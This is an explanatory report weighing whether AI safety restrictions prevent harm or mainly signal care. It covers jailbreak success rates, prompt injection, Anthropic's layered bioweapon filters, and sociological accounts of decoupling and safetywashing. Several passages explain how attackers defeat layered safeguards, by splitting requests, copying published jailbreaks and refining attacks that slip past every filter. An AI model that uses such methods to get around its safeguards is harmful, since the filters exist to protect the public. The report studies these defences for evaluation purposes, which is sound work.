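# Whether AI safety restrictions reduce harmful failures, and what institutions signal by adopting them

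## Kinds of restriction, and the steps between a refusal and a harm prevented

AI safety restrictions are measures that limit what an artificial intelligence system will say or do, or who may use it, to prevent harm. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to build a bomb, or a coding agent may need a person's approval to delete files. Companies that build or buy AI systems adopt such measures, as do public bodies. The measures may reduce harmful failures, meaning events in which a deployed system contributes to real harm. They also signal to courts, regulators, customers and the public that somebody took care, and an institution can value that appearance even if the measure prevents nothing. Why an institution adopted a restriction is therefore a separate question from whether the restriction works, though people often confuse the two.

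### The main restrictions, and who installs them

The most familiar restriction is built into the model. Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to refuse certain requests. They reward answers that people rate well, and they train the model on "jailbreaks", prompts written to extract a forbidden answer, until it declines those too. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge this training effective but imperfect, because developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

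Filters are separate programs that scan what the user types and what the model writes, and can block either. Bengio and colleagues rate them very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they take extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Developers often combine filters with refusal training so that one catches what the other misses.

With account monitoring, the developer watches for patterns of abuse by a user, then limits or bans that user. In October 2024, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, surveyed developers' practices and listed monitoring after release, blocking abusive prompts and banning users among them. GAO did not evaluate whether these practices worked, and said their efficacy might not be fully known.

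Age modes give younger users a more restricted product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a teenage version of ChatGPT with extra controls for parents and parental alerts, which notify a parent when a conversation turns dangerous. The company automatically moves users into this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

AI agents, which are systems that run code, send messages or take other actions, need limits on what they do as well as what they say. A business can confine an agent to a "sandbox", a closed environment cut off from the outside world, or require a person to approve certain steps. But a sandboxed agent cannot do jobs that need outside access, and people who approve an AI system's decisions tend to trust it too much.

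Finally, a developer can limit a model's release by keeping it in-house or offering it only through an app or a programming interface, instead of publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run it. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's refusals. Restrictions that depend on the developer's servers, such as filters and bans, do not apply to downloaded copies.

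The developer controls training, release and usually the filters and bans. The business customer decides what its agents may touch and who must approve their actions. A public body can do what any other customer does, and can also write rules that bind the other parties. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets safety requirements for general-purpose models. This division affects the evidence because each party sees only part of what happens. A developer has the logs of refused requests but rarely learns what the user did next.

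### From a refusal to a harm prevented

For a restriction to prevent harm from a single request, it first has to trigger, and it may not. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks in one conversation how to get at a car's ignition switch and in another which wires to touch together, with nothing in either question to trigger a refusal. Once triggered, the restriction has to withhold the part that matters, and keep withholding it when the user rephrases, switches language or opens a new account. If the user still obtains what the restriction was meant to withhold, that is a bypass. The user must also not get the same help from another system or source, which would be displacement. Finally, the request has to be one that would have led to harm, and the same question about poison may come from a novelist or a poisoner.

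These steps multiply:

harms prevented = attempts × share blocked × (1 − share displaced) × chance that an attempt leads to harm

Suppose that people make 100 harmful attempts, that the restriction blocks 90% of them, that half of the blocked users find the same help elsewhere, and that an attempt which succeeds has a 2% chance of ending in harm. Then the restriction prevents 100 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.9 harms. With no restriction there would have been two. So a measure that blocks nine attempts in ten has cut harm by 45%, and a developer that reports the 90% has reported a true number that answers a different question. (The sum counts all harms alike. If the harm in question is a mass killing, 0.9 of one is an enormous amount to prevent.)

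The averages can also mislead, because the people who are hardest to block may be the ones most likely to do damage. If ten of the hundred attempts come from determined people, each with a 20% chance of causing harm, and the other ninety come from idly curious people who would cause none, the average is still 2%. A restriction that stops only the ninety curious users blocks 90% of attempts but prevents no harm. One that stops all ten determined users for good prevents the two expected harms. The block rate alone therefore doesn't show how much harm a restriction prevents.

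The chance that an attempt leads to harm is the hardest term to estimate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for automated systems, between the probability that a system fails and the probability that a failure does damage. Estimating them separately requires test data with known error rates or a log of near misses, which are failures caught before they had any effect. Aviation has a mature confidential system for collecting near misses, but the equivalents in healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardised. The paper recommends asking the organisations that deploy the systems for their own audit data.

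Repeated attempts lower the share of users a restriction blocks. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which they obtain a forbidden output. If that rate is 10% and attempts are independent, all ten of a user's attempts fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a user who tries ten times gets through about 65% of the time. If all hundred people in the example tried ten times, the share blocked would be 35% and the restriction would prevent about 0.35 harms instead of 0.9. Real attempts are not independent, since the same prompt sent again may fail for the same reason, while a user who learns from each refusal will do better than this calculation implies. The calculation still helps explain why bans can matter more than their modest reputation suggests, because a user banned after three tries has a 27% chance of getting through. It also shows why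 a published success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries were allowed. Bengio and colleagues plot developers' own results for prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into a model's input, and count an attack as successful if it works within ten attempts. For major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, that rate fell but stayed relatively high.

A false positive is a harmless request or action that a restriction blocks. Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false positive rate blocks many harmless ones. In a million requests of which 100 are harmful, a filter with a 0.5% false positive rate blocks about 5,000 harmless requests along with 90 harmful ones, or roughly 55 for each. The developer would need a false positive rate below 0.01% to block no more harmless requests than harmful ones. Under the earlier assumptions, the filter prevents an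 expected 0.9 harms while blocking those 5,000 harmless requests. That tradeoff is clearly worthwhile if the harm is a bombing, but much less clearly so if it is a spam email.

### Why incident counts cannot settle the question

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Until 2022 the annual figure had stayed below 100. A separate OECD monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages, reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. Several companies added safeguards to new models during 2025, so a sceptic might take the increase in incidents as proof that restrictions fail.

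Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents mixes how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often a given use does harm. Only the last bears on whether restrictions work, and it can't be calculated from the count alone, which has no denominator.

The reporting is uneven as well. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, notes that the databases rely on media coverage, miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The record can also depend on individual volunteers. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) draws on a conversation with one of the prolific volunteers who submit articles to the AI Incident Database. This volunteer would stop looking for more articles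 on an incident when the coverage had nothing new to offer or when time ran out.

People who accept all this still draw opposite conclusions. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats the published counts as severe underestimates, since companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and reporting laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 set high thresholds. That is probably right about the level of harm, but counts that are far too low every year can still exaggerate the rise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, compared an index of incidents with an index of usage and found usage growing substantially faster. The paper acknowledges that its incident index draws partly on disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on how much the companies spend on detection and include harms they prevented. Such a count rises when a company gets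 better at catching abuse. In Stanford HAI's own survey of businesses, the share reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although the firms that had incidents tended to have more of them.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users bring it up. They estimated about 2.4 million such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which a failure could occur rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to improved safeguards. The estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's figures, which it applies to every other chatbot. The failure rates come from OpenAI's scoring of its own models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true rates were probably lower in both years. The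 estimate also counts bad answers as harms, with no information about what happened to the users. The researchers' classifier gave a 59% probability that use is up and harm per use is down. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not identify themselves and failed attacks go unreported.

Self-driving cars show what better data would look like. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report its collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used those records in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* to check the AI Incident Database, which held 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. They concluded that statistically correcting media-based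 counts is not enough to determine risk, and that expert panels have to interpret the result. Chatbots have no public measure of use comparable to miles driven. Even if they did, a change in the rate of incidents would not show whether a restriction caused it, since a new restriction often arrives together with a new model.

### Which studies could

To isolate the effect of a restriction, a study has to compare people who met it with similar people who did not, and it has to look at harm as well as at answers. From strongest to weakest, the available designs cover these steps of the chain:

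| Design | Blocking | Repeated attempts | Displacement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | Yes | Yes | Yes, if researchers can observe outcomes |
| Before-and-after test | Yes | If the test includes them | Only with outcome data, and other causes may interfere |
| Covert test | Yes, on the live product | Yes | No |
| Benchmark | Yes, often on the model alone | Only if testers retry | No |

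In a randomised holdout, a company turns a restriction on for most users, leaves a random few without it, and compares what happens in the two groups. Because users are assigned at random, a reliable difference in harm must come from the restriction. The comparison also accounts for displacement, since a blocked user who finds the help elsewhere and does damage with it still counts in the restricted group. With two harms per million requests in one group and 1.1 in the other, as in the example above, about 30 million requests per group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The largest chatbots could easily supply that many requests, but finding out what users did afterwards is much harder. No company should switch off its refusals on bomb-making for a random tenth of the public, so the design suits milder measures, such as the threshold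 for a parental alert or an extra approval step for an agent.

Before-and-after tests are easier to run, and outsiders can do them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, for example, used more than 4,000 prompts around the launch of that mode. But other changes over the same period could also explain a difference in results. A comparison group helps rule these out. If harm fell among 17-year-olds after the launch of a teenage mode and held steady among 18-year-olds, the mode would be the most likely explanation. A test that compares only the system's answers before and after, with no data on users, is a repeated benchmark and doesn't show whether harm to users changed.

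In a covert test, investigators use the live product as an ordinary customer would. GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way for *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, and its prompts led to denied requests, removed information and suspended accounts. A test of the model alone would have missed the suspensions. But a handful of covert attempts can show only that a bypass is possible, not how often real offenders manage one or what they would have done without it.

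Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they measure the least of any evaluation method. GAO noted in 2024 that evaluation lacks common standards and that test questions can leak into a model's training data. Results also depend on how hard testers try to get around a model's restrictions. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate safety benchmark under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included jailbreaks. Stanford HAI also compared what developers had published for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and found that results on shared safety and responsibility benchmarks were mostly missing, so outsiders often cannot compare even the share of prompts each model blocks.

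## The case that restrictions prevent harm

People who believe that restrictions prevent harm argue that most would-be misusers are unskilled and give up early, that extra effort and the risk of detection deter many of the rest, and that imperfect restrictions add up when a developer combines them. This argument does not require any single restriction to be hard to beat. AI developers make it in the reports they publish to justify releasing a model, and Bengio and colleagues make a more cautious version in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helps run that report's secretariat.

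### Why a leaky restriction can still stop a novice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The report concerns people with some scientific training, but no expertise, who want to build a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic expects such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because the work is long and easy to get wrong.

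If so, a restriction does not have to withhold every answer. Suppose a project needs 30 answers, and the user has a 90% chance of extracting each one. The chance of extracting all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4%. (The user's real odds are better than that, since a textbook may supply the missing three.)

Anthropic ran a public challenge to test how hard it is to keep extracting prohibited answers. Of the 339 people who got past an early version of its filters on one question about chemical weapons, only four got answers to all eight questions. Each of the four spent at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. They were skilled, and they had feedback on whether their answers were right, which a novice working alone would lack.

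But a novice can copy an expert's jailbreak, so the argument about unskilled users holds only while working jailbreaks are hard to find. Bengio and colleagues cite a project in which members of the public submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Much of Anthropic's reasoning is about keeping jailbreaks scarce.

### Effort and the risk of getting caught

The deterrence argument treats misuse as a choice with costs. A would-be misuser has reason to try when

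p × B > c + q × L

where p is the chance of success, B is what success is worth to that person, c is the cost of trying, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if caught. Refusals and filters lower p and raise c, while monitoring raises q. Take a fraudster who expects $1,000 from a scam. With no restrictions, a 90% chance of success and $50 of effort, the scam is well worth trying. If restrictions cut the chance to 50%, raise the effort to $300 and add a 10% risk of losing $3,000, the expected gain is $500 against a cost of $600. None of the restrictions had to be close to perfect. (The fraudster may of course turn to another system.) Someone set on mass murder may value success so highly that no plausible cost outweighs it, and against that person the argument depends almost entirely on lowering p.

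Repeated attempts raise an attacker's odds of a bypass, but they also give the developer more chances to notice. If monitoring has an independent 5% chance of flagging each attempt, a user who makes 40 attempts has an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. It also began storing all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

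There is good evidence that developers detect misuse but much less that restrictions deter it, partly because people who are deterred from trying leave no record. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and biological misuse, and said it had passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. Only one of the cases involved its most capable models. Restrictions may have kept misusers away from those models, but so may their higher price or their release to the public only in June.

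### When layers add up

Combining filters with refusal training is a simple form of what Bengio and colleagues call "defence-in-depth", which means stacking independent restrictions. They compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together, which reduces infections substantially even though none of them is fully effective alone.

The arithmetic is attractive. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they share the same blind spot, the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the other two, and the combination still misses 10%. Most real systems probably fall somewhere between. Suppose that 1% of attacks beat every layer and that the layers err independently on the rest, with each layer still missing 10% overall:

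| How the errors are related | Three layers miss | Four layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% of attacks beat every layer | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| Same blind spot | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, a small share of shared failures lets through about ten times as many attacks as would get through if the layers failed independently, and a fourth layer barely helps. A developer that multiplies the miss rates of its layers is assuming independent failures, as in the top row. To find out which row applies, it has to test the second layer on the attacks that beat the first, and the third on those that beat both.

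Layers of safeguards with similar parts tend to miss the same attacks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's filters are language models. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of prohibited and permitted uses. If that list omits a dangerous topic, the input and output filters may both let it through. A disguised request that fools the main model may also fool a filter that processes text similarly.

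Some attacks, such as the split-up questions about a car's ignition, contain nothing that any layer can detect. Attackers also make the layers' misses correlated, because they discard attempts that any layer stops and keep refining those that get past every layer. Miss rates measured on a fixed set of test attacks therefore tend to overstate how well the combined layers work against a determined attacker.

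Developers can reduce the overlap by using layers that work differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version of Anthropic's filters, which combines programs that read text with "probes" that read the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the protected model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Restrictions outside the AI system differ even more. Bengio and colleagues include controls on the reagents that a biological attack requires, and a cleverly worded prompt doesn't help an attacker buy a reagent that a supplier refuses to sell.

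### Anthropic's reasoning in May 2025

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy tied the protections on each model to its capabilities. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model could do this. But Opus 4 had clearly beaten its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it activated the protections as a precaution.

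Anthropic took this precaution under its own policy, which, according to its announcement, required stricter protections for any model that it had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. It had also begun preparing before it had to, so that the protections would be ready when needed and it could start fixing their faults early. It reserved the right to drop them if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

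The new filters initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", methods that work on most questions in a field and so could help somebody through a whole project. They were not designed to suppress isolated facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

Refusal training and filters block answers directly. Most of the other layers shorten the time a jailbreak stays useful. Slower but more accurate monitoring detects bypasses afterwards. A bounty programme pays up to $26,000 to people who report universal jailbreaks, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for others. Anthropic then retrains its filters on variations of each discovered attack. In one test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying it could take days. Customers with a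 legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the filters. Separate security measures protect the model's weights from theft.

Anthropic also tested how much a working jailbreak helps by asking 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had the restricted model with an expert's jailbreak built in. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the search-only group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems. This supports Anthropic's belief that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. However, a trial with eight people per group could easily miss a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak would have the same effect.

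Anthropic was unusually specific about the risk it accepted, saying it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". That is at most 73 days a year. Anthropic considered this tolerable because a novice needs sustained help and most jailbreaks degrade the answers. But the estimate doesn't specify how the days are spaced, and a novice whose project would keep being interrupted if they were scattered might be able to finish it if all 73 were consecutive.

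The weakest part of the reasoning is the assumption that a novice needs sustained help from the model. If one good session is enough, a jailbreak that lasts only a day can provide the help they need. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might obtain a plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, but said it had no confident view of how likely this was. It left such cases out of its main analysis and accepted weaker protection against them, as it did for weapons outside its focus.

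### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped much of the scheme around them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the third version, from February, Anthropic (2026) separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It judged that ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost and had pushed it to build better filters, but that the thresholds had worked less well. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a plan to maintain or improve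 the ASL-3 protections but does not guarantee that they will stop attackers who keep adapting.

With Fable 5, Anthropic blocked a much wider range of topics. It said at launch that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, because models had become better at practical scientific work and it now worried about well-resourced attackers as well as novices. Fable 5's filters cover most of biology and chemistry, along with cyberattacks and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter triggers, a less capable model answers instead. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, the same model with some of these restrictions lifted.

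Anthropic soon had to revise the wider filters. One jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models had returned by 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This supports the claim that Anthropic can fix a known jailbreak quickly, but it is little evidence about unknown ones. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test before launch. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again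 offered a restricted model to everyone and a less restricted one to verified organisations.

A safety layer also has to be switched on to prevent harm. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that for eleven months it had run contractors' conversations without the filters that block dangerous biology, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are easier to identify than the general public, so the danger was probably smaller than it would have been with the same number of public chats. Still, estimates of how often a filter fails don't cover the routes where a company never installed it.

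### What would show this view to be wrong

Bengio and colleagues concede that "attackers still succeed at a high rate" and that safeguards vary in how effective they are and how well they have been proven in the real world. The argument about novices can hold even if expert testers succeed. The shortage of real-world evidence is a bigger problem because the case is about preventing real harm.

A year without a mass-casualty attack would prove little, because such attacks are so rare that the year would probably have been quiet anyway. Several other observations would count heavily against the view:

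- Researchers repeat Anthropic's virus-planning trial with more people and a jailbreak that anyone can find online, and the jailbreak group does as well as the group with an unrestricted model.
- Novices turn out to need only one or two sessions with a model to get most of the useful help.
- Universal jailbreaks stay public and usable for weeks at a time, or sell for far more than the $26,000 that Anthropic pays for a report. Anthropic itself lists a higher market price as a warning sign.
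- Testers run the second and third layers on attacks that beat the first, and most of those attacks get through.
- Police and developers reconstruct real cases and regularly find that unskilled offenders met a refusal, kept trying and got what they needed without anyone noticing.
- A randomised holdout large enough to detect a worthwhile reduction finds as much harm among restricted users as among unrestricted ones.

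## The case that restrictions are adopted mainly to be seen

Some sociologists and critics of the AI industry argue that institutions adopt many safety measures mainly for the credit they bring. A company can mention a safety filter in a press release or sales contract the day it adds one, but evidence that the filter prevents harm may take years to gather, and often nobody gathers it. The argument does not require anyone to be lying. It grew out of research on schools, hospitals and public agencies, where sincere people kept up rules that had little connection with results.

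### Rules that pay off whether or not they work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, offered an explanation for why organisations have so many rules and programmes that barely affect their daily work. They argued that formal structure does more than help coordinate complicated tasks, which was the usual explanation. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation looks like, and one that looks proper attracts money and trust and is harder to blame, even if the structure does nothing for the work.

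One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which an employer needs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it. Another is the economic analysis that a company commissions to support its plans. Perhaps nobody reads or believes it, but if the plans fail, the managers can show they followed a prudent procedure.

Meyer and Rowan expected this less where customers can easily judge a product, because a firm then has to make a good one. An education is much harder to inspect than a car, so schools rely more on certified teachers and approved courses. By this reasoning, restrictions whose failures users notice at once, such as spam filters, should be the least likely to become empty. Restrictions against rare or hidden harms should be the most likely, because a user can see a refusal but not whether it prevented anything. The paper was theoretical, offering hypotheses for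 other researchers to test, and did not measure how common the pattern was.

Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) explain in *Minimum Viable Ethics* that the law lacked specific requirements, so companies interpreted it themselves and built ceremonial structures that undermined the law. This is an example of symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible form of a measure without changing practice or outcomes. Courts can reinforce it by accepting these structures as proof that a company obeyed the law.

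Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had become partly a ritual. Auditors often check whether an organisation has a well-documented system of controls, because that is easier than checking the work itself. An auditor of an AI company faces the same temptation. The auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the company has a policy on red-teaming, in which testers attack its systems, but needs far longer to find out whether the testing makes those systems safer.

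Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) examined plans for disasters such as huge oil spills and nuclear war. Clarke called many of them "fantasy documents" because they promised control over events that nobody knew how to control. The plans still reassured people. A company's plan for recovering from the theft of a dangerous model could have the same weakness if nobody has rehearsed it.

### How the gap opens, and why it lasts

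Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work. This gap can develop without anyone planning it. Suppose newspapers report that several people harmed themselves after talking to a company's chatbot. Journalists, parents and politicians want the company to say soon what it is doing about it.

Suppose a company adds a filter that detects talk of self-harm and displays a helpline number. Anyone can check that the filter exists, and the company can announce that it showed the helpline number 500,000 times last month. But nobody knows how many of the users who saw it were in danger, how many called, or whether the calls helped. To find out, the company would have to follow users after they left the chat, and ideally compare them with a randomly chosen group who weren't shown the number.

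Probably no one in the company would push for that study. The product manager's bonus depends on launches and user numbers, and the safety team already has a figure that rises every month. If the study finds a benefit, it only confirms what the company has been telling people. If it finds none, it embarrasses everyone involved and may be used in a lawsuit. So the company keeps the filter and never runs the study, even if everyone involved sincerely wants to protect users.

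Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and governments tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because inspection implies distrust and may reveal something awkward. They also noticed that organisations describe their goals as activities. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they wrote. An AI company does much the same when it reports how many requests it blocked but not how much harm it prevented.

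*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction from the organisational scholars Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell. Policy–practice decoupling occurs when staff don't carry out a policy, and means–ends decoupling occurs when they carry it out faithfully but it has little to do with the outcome it is supposed to produce. Anthropic ran contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, which was a gap between policy and practice, although an honest mistake would produce the same gap as indifference. A filter that runs on every conversation but only sends determined users to another chatbot would be means–ends decoupling.

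Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling has become more common. As outsiders demand more transparency, an organisation looks dishonest if it ignores its own policy, so it carries the policy out whether or not the policy achieves anything. If they are right, inspections that only check whether a restriction is switched on will miss much of the problem.

### Safetywashing, safety theatre and too much governance

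Critics of AI companies call part of this "safetywashing", a term modelled on "greenwashing". It means misleading people into thinking that an AI product is safe or that its maker puts safety first. A company might publicise a safety team that has little power, or adopt whichever definition of safety is easiest to meet. Unlike "decoupling", the term is always an accusation. Safetywashing also weakens the incentive to do real safety work, because the company has already received credit for it.

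In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 public documents about safety from three companies that make general-purpose chatbots. They used critical discourse analysis, which is close reading to identify whose interests a text's language serves. The documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments but left unclear who would answer for a failure. They presented risk as broad and urgent, and offered internal committees, constant monitoring and gradual release as the response. De and colleagues conclude that this language makes companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

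These documents show how companies present their safeguards, not how well the safeguards work. A company with excellent filters and a company with useless ones could publish the same document, and both would want to look like good stewards. The method also depends on the researchers' judgement, so readers who trust the companies more might interpret some passages differently. The missing accountability is easier to check, because readers can see whether a document names who must act when a safeguard fails.

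Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, make the more radical claim that safety measures for chatbots that behave like people may worsen the harm they are meant to reduce. They argue that human-like features encourage one-sided emotional attachment and keep users engaged, which is profitable. The harm grows gradually with the attachment, a process they call "harm creep". Companies treat each harm as a malfunction or a user's mistake, and respond with disclosures and a better-behaved personality. But a kinder, more principled personality is also easier to become attached to. Maeda and Buening call this response "safety theater", and want outside monitoring and limits on the incentive to exploit attachment.

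If this argument is right, some restrictions do more harm than good, which is a much stronger claim than ordinary decoupling. The argument is plausible for companion chatbots but has much less force for a filter on bomb-making, where users' attachment is not a concern. A company could test it by randomly assigning users to receive warm or plain refusals and comparing how dependent each group became over the following months.

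Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, suggests that more regulation may leave organisations with less control over their AI systems. Frimpong separates the visible apparatus of governance, such as committees and policies, from the actual ability to change or stop a system, and proposes four ways in which the apparatus could grow while the ability shrinks:

- Authority fragments. In a bank that uses AI to approve loans, the technology, compliance, legal, data and operations teams each control a part, and no one clearly controls the whole.
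- The organisation adds symbolic bodies, such as an ethics committee that cannot veto a launch.
- Control moves to outside vendors, who update the model in ways that the bank cannot see, although the bank remains accountable for the results.
- Authority becomes paralysed, so that nobody intervenes effectively when something goes wrong.

Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it. Even if organisations with more rules had less control, the rules might not be the cause, since regulators tend to impose the most rules where systems are already complicated. A better test would be to measure how long comparable organisations take to shut down a faulty system before and after a new regulation. Some rules would presumably shorten that time, especially a rule that made a named person responsible for the shutdown.

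### What ethics staff describe

Researchers have spent more time studying how safety work happens inside companies. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies with between about 6,000 and hundreds of thousands of employees. Colleagues were usually friendly towards the ethics staff, and the researchers found three obstacles larger than open hostility.

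Product launches took priority. Teams often consulted ethics staff at the end of development, when a serious change would delay the release, and product managers controlled the time and money. Performance measures also made changes hard to justify. A former intern at a company that depended on user engagement said the job was to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it, but the intern never saw evidence that concrete. Finally, frequent reorganisations, which gave the same intern three bosses in three months, broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done.

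One director told the researchers, "I haven't had the need to consult the fairness team," and said that the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

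Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. They asked separately whether ethics staff had established regular procedures and whether those procedures changed products. Many staff had made progress on procedures, including required documentation, release reviews and shared testing tools, but they had much less influence over whether products changed as a result. At one company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a major product three months before its launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

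The staff in this study found measurement relatively easy because it didn't interfere with anyone's plans, which slightly complicates Meyer and Rowan's expectation that organisations would avoid it. Conflict began when the staff asked for a fix. One team built a fairness measure into its company's standard testing platform, where engineers could see it beside the business figures, and still struggled to get people to act on it. But these were measures of how a product behaved, and measuring what happened to users afterwards would be harder and more awkward for the company.

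Both studies have limits. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or lawyers may have silenced the people with the worst stories. Ethics staff also see only part of a product decision. Both sets of interviews are more than three years old, which is a long time in this industry.

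Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025 in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that practitioners now know more about responsible AI, more of the work is routine, and companies use more toolkits and guidelines. But many practitioners still lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools often don't fit the product they are working on.

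Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is good evidence about what practitioners experience but weak evidence about whether their work prevents harm. The studies also mainly cover the West. Around 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included any from Asia, so the review provides little evidence about Chinese developers.

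### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law is more a disclosure rule than a restriction, because it doesn't ban biased tools. But it gave outsiders a rare chance to count how many organisations adopted a visible, legally required measure.

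For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

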